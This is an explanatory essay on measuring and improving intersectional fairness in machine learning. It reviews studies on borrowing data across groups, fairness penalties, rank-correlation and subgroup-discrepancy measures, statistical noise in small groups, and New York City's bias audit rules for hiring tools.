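The idea of borrowing existed before 2022 and drew criticism soon after. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed how 30 papers on AI fairness handled intersectionality. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", took 75 relevant results and kept those from AI venues. They assessed each paper using questions based on six themes that the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge consider central to intersectionality. They counted a paper as engaging with a theme if it answered at least one of the three or four questions about it, even implicitly.

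| Theme | Papers that engaged with it |
|---|---|
| Complexity | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Relationality (how groups and social structures relate) | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Power | 53% |

The criteria were easy to meet, since one of the questions about power was only whether the paper mentioned it. When the reviewers counted only papers that answered at least three questions on a theme, the share covering relationality fell from 60% to 7%. Papers that cited intersectionality scholarship did better on power, at 64% against 25% for the rest. But only eight of the 30 papers cited none, and only one reader may have judged each of 19 papers. Still, the pattern fits Kong's complaint that the field reduces intersectionality to comparing subgroups.

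Ovalle and colleagues criticize a 2018 paper by James Foulds and colleagues that used data on well-represented groups, such as white women and Black men, to fill in what the data lacked about Black women. They think researchers who borrow in this way without stating their social assumptions "entirely miss the point of intersectionality as a critical framework", though they do not reject statistical methods as such.

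Wang and colleagues had proposed much the same thing, yet the reviewers cite their paper as a good example of statistical work that preserves the "unique social and historical characteristics of intersecting groups". They also credit Wang and colleagues with discussing their assumptions in more depth than others did. However, in a table at the end, the reviewers tag the paper's treatment of the source of bias as "statistical", which they define as locating bias in the model or the data and not in systems of oppression. As a group, papers with that tag engaged least with the six themes.

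The two verdicts are compatible. Wang and colleagues deliberately considered only algorithmic effects, which explains the tag, and they warned about what their proposal could not show, which probably explains the praise. But the warnings don't change the procedure, and a developer who ran the two experiments but ignored them would be doing what the review condemns.

### Later evidence on borrowing

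Researchers have since combined borrowing with artificial data. *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (2024) generates examples of a small group using data from the larger groups that contain it. For African American women, those groups are women and African Americans. The method works on lists of numbers, which an encoder can produce from images and text, so it need not create a face for anyone to look at. Wang and colleagues left open whether that settles the moral question.

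Borrowing should work better the more a combined group resembles its parents. In a simulation based on the book site Goodreads, *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026) gave people who belonged to two book clubs the average of the clubs' tastes. Methods that pooled data across the clubs made better recommendations over time than one that learned about each combination separately. But the simulation assumed the resemblance, and even so, one pooling method did less well when recommending five books at once. It could only adopt one club's whole list, whereas the best method combined choices from several.

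Results from real survey data are somewhat encouraging. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) examined American survey answers from 2017 to 2021 as a benchmark for simulated respondents. Adding up the separate effects of people's characteristics approximated well how groups with a combination of those characteristics answered. The paper cautions that group averages can add up in this way even when individual outcomes do not, and Wang and colleagues' experiments are about predicting individuals.

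*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) also found few effects peculiar to combinations of attributes. It audited 13 open language models with 10,000 invented Indian personas and 738 subgroups. On average, 3.0% of the subgroups, or about 22 per model, showed an effect beyond the sum of their attributes' separate effects. Most of these involved a single pair of attributes. If other data look like this, borrowing records from other groups will usually be safe but occasionally quite wrong, and a good average result will not show which groups it fails for. However, the audit measured how models treat personas, not whether one group's records help predict another's outcomes.

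### Fairness methods that struggle with small groups

Developers can also leave the data unchanged and add a fairness penalty to training, but having few examples causes problems there too. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) penalise a model according to the mutual information between people's identities and its predictions. Mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other, and it is zero only when the two are independent. They tested the method on a standard income dataset with eight groups defined by race, sex and relationship status.

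The method worked less well for equal opportunity than for two other definitions of fairness. Equal opportunity counts only people whose true label is yes, who make up about a quarter of this dataset. The estimates were least reliable for underrepresented groups, particularly non-white ones, even though Monnier and colleagues had merged all non-white people into one category. Every gap was still within their limit of 0.2, but that limit is generous, since a model that recognised 90% of the people labelled yes in one group and 70% in another would pass.

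A penalty can also make a model less accurate by pushing it to close a gap that a few unusual people in a small group created by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this "fairness overfitting" and proposes a method, SAFER, that mainly penalises gaps too large for chance to explain easily. In tests with many small groups, SAFER balanced fairness and accuracy better than the methods it was compared with.

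A penalty that applies only when chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap can miss real disadvantage in small groups. Suppose a model recognises about half of the qualified people in a group, and compare that group with a much larger population. If the group has 25 qualified members, the gap has to reach roughly 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, but with 2,500 members it has to reach only 2. The penalty would therefore largely miss a real gap of 15 points in the smaller group but apply to a gap of 5 points in the larger one. The court in *Moore v Hughes Helicopter* reasoned in much the same way.

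### Advice to developers

Sometimes the right response may be not to build the model, an option that none of the technical remedies includes. Cava Lab's *Translating Intersectionality to Fair Machine Learning* (2023), which summarises a commentary led by Elle Lett, argues that machine learning may be unsuitable for some uses if the data cannot adequately represent marginalised groups.

In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (2025), Vethman, Smit and colleagues tried to turn such arguments into practical advice. From 268 papers that mentioned intersectionality at two AI ethics conferences, they selected 63 that took a broad view of it and extracted 206 recommendations. They grouped these under five themes: working with other disciplines, reflecting on the team's own position in society, sharing control with affected communities, examining power and social context, and questioning data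 and metrics. The last theme includes asking whether AI suits the problem and supplementing numbers with interviews and focus groups. Interviews and focus groups are useful when a group is small, because 20 people are too few for a reliable error rate but can explain a good deal about how a system fails them.

The researchers discussed their recommendations with 27 people at a Dutch research institute, who raised two obstacles. The first was the workplace. One participant said most projects try to do as much as possible with the available data without asking whether the analysis will give a meaningful answer, and others said funding sometimes makes an AI solution a goal in itself. The second was fear of not knowing enough. People wanted a checklist and hesitated to start without one, and one person asked how to check every intersection when there could be so many.

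Vethman and colleagues encourage developers to start small, for instance by inviting a colleague from another field or contacting a few civil society organisations. They acknowledge that their participants all worked at one European institute and had chosen to attend, and that no activists or people harmed by algorithms had evaluated the advice. The workshop collected opinions about the recommendations but did not test whether following them makes a system fairer.

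## How to measure fairness across many groups

With two groups, a developer can measure fairness by subtracting one group's true positive rate (TPR) from the other's. Most measures for more than two groups also use subtraction. Some compare each group with the whole population, while others, such as the max TPR difference, take the largest gap between any two groups. Wang and colleagues argue that both kinds leave out important information, and that the problem gets worse as the number of groups grows.

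### What a single gap hides

Suppose three groups have TPRs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 under another. The max TPR difference is 0.7 in both cases, although the middle group does far better under the second model. With 50 groups, the measure would use the TPRs of only two.

A footnote in the paper mentions adding up the gaps between all pairs of groups. With three groups, this sum is always twice the largest gap, or 1.4 here, so it wouldn't separate these two models either. It can only help with four or more groups.

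Comparing each group with the overall average tends to single out minorities, because the majority largely determines that average. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the qualified people in a majority group and 50% of those in a minority that makes up a tenth of the qualified population. The average is 77%, so the majority is 3 points from it and the minority is 27. Swapping the two rates lowers the average to 53%, but the distances are still 3 and 27. The minority has the larger deviation whether the model treats it worse or better. Measures that ignore the sign of the deviation also hide whether a fairness algorithm has corrected too little or too much.

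These measures would also give the same result if the labels "Black Female" and "White Male" were swapped throughout a dataset. They therefore favour no group, but Wang and colleagues find this odd in work on intersectionality, where the history of oppressed groups is supposed to count.

### The ranking experiments

They propose looking at how the groups rank as well as the gap between them. Their first test used the income task and four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each algorithm, they ranked the groups by true positive rate (TPR), from 1 for the highest to 4 for the lowest, and tracked the ranks of the groups with the lowest and highest base rates (the share whose true label is yes).

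| Algorithm | Max TPR difference, in points | Average rank, lowest base rate | Average rank, highest base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.9 ± 2.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| RWT | 2.8 ± 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| RDC | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| LOS | 4.7 ± 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| GRP | 18.2 ± 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GRY | 6.7 ± 1.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

RWT cut the gap from 13.9 points to 2.8, but the group with the lowest base rate still ranked below the group with the highest, as it did under every algorithm. GRY halved the gap without changing either group's rank in any of the five runs. GRP widened the gap.

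With more groups, following two of them is no longer enough, so the authors measured how closely the order of all the TPRs matches the order of the base rates. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Take four invented groups:

| Group | Base rate | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.79 |

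Four groups make six pairs. In every pair except groups 2 and 3, the group with the higher base rate also has the higher TPR. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The max TPR difference is only 0.03, so a developer who looked at the gap alone would probably be satisfied.

The authors calculated tau for groups defined by race and disability, by marital status and sex, and by marital status, sex and disability. RWT and RDC tended to preserve the order of the base rates less than GRP and GRY did. On the income task with groups defined by race and disability, five of the six models had a statistically significant correlation. The best algorithm depended on the measure, as GRY had the smallest gap and RWT had the lowest rank correlation. It also depended on the choice of groups, since RWT had a much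 smaller gap than GRY when the same task used race and sex.

### Choosing comparisons

Wang and colleagues would still measure gaps between groups, but they advise developers to have a reason for the groups they compare, as social scientists do, instead of automatically comparing the groups with the highest and lowest numbers. One study they mention compares working-class women with working-class men, and another compares Latina domestic workers with an earlier generation of African American domestic workers. Machine learning researchers who choose a reference group often choose white men, which can reinforce the idea that white men are the norm.

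Before releasing a model, developers should report results for every subgroup. A full table is unwieldy when training dozens of versions, so Russakovsky and her coauthors suggest supplementing the usual gap between groups with one or two other numbers at that stage, such as the ranks of two groups or the rank correlation.

### How much the rank correlation can show

The full table is better advice than the rank correlation, which shares some of the flaws it was meant to address. The paper does not discuss this, but the two three-group models described earlier rank the groups in the same order, so they also have the same tau. Exchanging the labels of Black women and white men doesn't change tau either, because each base rate stays paired with the same TPR.

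Tau uses the base rate as a stand-in for social position. This is reasonable for income, but a group with a high rate of public health coverage is not necessarily privileged.

Tau also ignores the size of the gaps. TPRs of 0.90, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30 would give the same 0.67 as the example above, though the largest gap would be 0.60 instead of 0.03. The authors respond that even small gaps do serious harm if every algorithm ranks the same group lower, because the effects compound. Whether the effects compound depends on how the decisions are combined. If people must pass six models in a row, and each accepts 82% of one group and 79% of another, about 30% of the first group and 24% of the second get through. But if one acceptance out of three is enough and the models err independently, over 99% of each group succeeds.

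Real models may not err independently. Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) describes a study of 3.4 million people who made 4 million job applications, all screened by one vendor's software. The study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), found that applicants would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. This supports the worry about repeated disadvantage, though it concerns shared software and not small gaps in TPR. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. Sharing one can change who those people are, and the paper agrees that it would be especially concerning if they came disproportionately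 from one race or gender.

Some correlation between base rates and TPRs is also to be expected from a good predictor, a point the 2022 paper leaves out. Suppose a model is calibrated within each group, so that of the people to whom it gives a 30% probability, 30% really do have a positive label. If the features reveal nothing useful, the model can only give each person the group's base rate. The group's TPR, which in this study is an average probability, then equals its base rate, and tau is 1. For any calibrated model,

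TPR = b + k(1 − b)

where b is the group's base rate and k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in the group's labels that the predictions explain. With k at 0.5 for every group, base rates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 produce TPRs of 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The orders match again, and they will match whenever the features are equally informative about every group but not perfect.

A high tau is therefore weak evidence that a model adds unfairness. Wang and colleagues could reasonably reply that they worry about models carrying existing inequality forward, which a calibrated model may well do. Even so, it makes more sense to compare a fairness algorithm's tau with the baseline's than with zero.

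The significance test also has a problem. The study combined its five runs with Fisher's method, which assumes that the runs are independent. But each run divided the same Californian records in a new way, so the runs share many of the same people. Five independent results, each with a p-value of 0.10, combine to about 0.01. If the five were one result repeated, the correct figure would still be 0.10. The study's runs fall between these two cases, so its combined p-values probably overstate the evidence. The four-group table doesn't depend on this test.

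### Separating unfairness from noise

When groups are small, chance differences can look like unfairness on any of these measures. Suppose a model's true acceptance rate for qualified people is 70% in every group, but the test data contain only 25 qualified people per group. By chance alone, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would average about 19 percentage points with four groups and about 46 with 100. Wang and colleagues suggest error bars for small groups but otherwise leave noise outside the scope of their paper.

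Himmelreich and colleagues focus on small groups. They argue that these groups raise moral as well as statistical problems for anyone checking whether a model is fair, and they set out requirements to guide the search for a solution. Groups quickly become small as attributes are combined. For example, six attributes with 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 6 possible values make 2,592 subgroups, so a dataset of 100,000 people would have an average of fewer than 39 per subgroup.

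One way to reduce noise is to multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, as Kearns and colleagues do. In their 2022 study, Russakovsky and her coauthors objected that this plays down small groups. For example, a model might accept 500 of 1,000 applicants, rejecting all ten members of one group and accepting 90 of the 200 members of another. Measured from the overall acceptance rate of 50%, the weighted gaps are 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the small group and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for the large one. By this measure, a shortfall of 5 points in the large group is twice as serious as the complete exclusion of the small one.

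A newer measure has the same drawback. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) introduced a method that compares each subgroup's share of the accepted people with its share of the rejected people and reports the subgroup with the largest difference. In the example, the small group makes up none of the accepted people and 2% of the rejected, a difference of 0.02. The large group makes up 18% of the accepted and 22% of the rejected, a difference of 0.04, so the method would report the large group. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues proved in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) that the two measures always pick the same worst subgroup for a given classifier.

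Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy needs far less data than many other ways of comparing two populations, and an optimisation program can search for the worst subgroup without checking each one. Němeček and colleagues tested it on the same five Census tasks as the 2022 study. The public coverage task, with 12 attributes, had more than 56 million possible subgroups. When they allowed the more flexible kind of subgroup that Kearns and colleagues use, their search consistently found worse unfairness than the auditor in the Kearns method (the 2022 study's GRY). A model could therefore pass that auditor's check and still exceed the limit on unfairness. Němeček and colleagues accept that neglecting small groups is a real failing, but see value in checking all the groups that are large enough.

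Himmelreich and colleagues sketch a proposal based on simple hypothesis testing. Such a test can hold every group to the same standard. For example, it might set a minimum accuracy of 70% and fail the model on a group only if the whole 90% confidence interval around its measured accuracy for that group is below 70%. For a group of 1,000 people, the model would fail if its measured accuracy were below about 68%. For a group of 50, it would fail only below about 59%, so a model that was right about just 30 of the 50 would pass.

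In this version, the uncertainty disadvantages the small group. A regulator could instead require the developer to show that the model reaches 70%. By the same formula, the model would then have to get at least 40 of the 50 right. Many adequate models would fail that test, and the developer would have a reason to collect more data.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a "no-power zone" in which a group is too small for the data to establish unfairness. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns the same idea into a score called significant excess, which is the distance between zero and the nearest end of the confidence interval. A gap of 15 points with a margin of error of 5 scores 10, while a gap of 15 with a margin of 20 scores zero because the interval includes zero. The overall measure is the average score across subgroups.

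This makes it easy to compare models, but a zero can mean either that a group is doing fine or that nobody can tell. The error bars that Wang and colleagues suggest distinguish these cases, with 0 ± 1 for the first and 15 ± 20 for the second, but someone has to read 2,592 of them. A 5% test would also fail about 130 subgroups by chance if a model exactly met the minimum for every one.

### New York's audit rule

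New York City law requires a simple intersectional measurement. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may not use automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor checks the tools for bias every year. *Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the ratio is a category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate among the categories being compared.

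The rules include a sample audit of 2,571 applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.979 by sex and 0.84 by race, but 0.789 for the combined categories. The 0.789 ratio is for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90.

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the sample, the auditor could drop three combined categories, which total 73 people. The lowest remaining ratio would be 0.806, for Black men. Dropping the categories would therefore move the lowest ratio from just below to just above 0.8, the "four-fifths" threshold that US employment regulators commonly use to identify possible discrimination.

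*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) argues that the exclusion can remove the groups the law is meant to protect. The rules reduce this problem a little by requiring the auditor to justify each exclusion and still publish the category's size and selection rate, from which anyone can calculate the missing ratio. This is close to what Wang and colleagues recommend, except that the rules do not require error bars.

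According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the law does not require any specific action after a poor audit result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. In December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

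Even a careful audit by sex and race can miss unfairness if it combines different jobs, which the city's guidance allows. Dunham reports that in the hiring study, 26% of Black applicants had applied for at least one position where the software failed the four-fifths test for their group. Pooling the positions hid this, because the software could favour a group for some jobs and disadvantage it for others. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found a similar pattern at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women were 51.5% of those registered and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. But the ratio of women's to men's chances of being shortlisted was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time ones.
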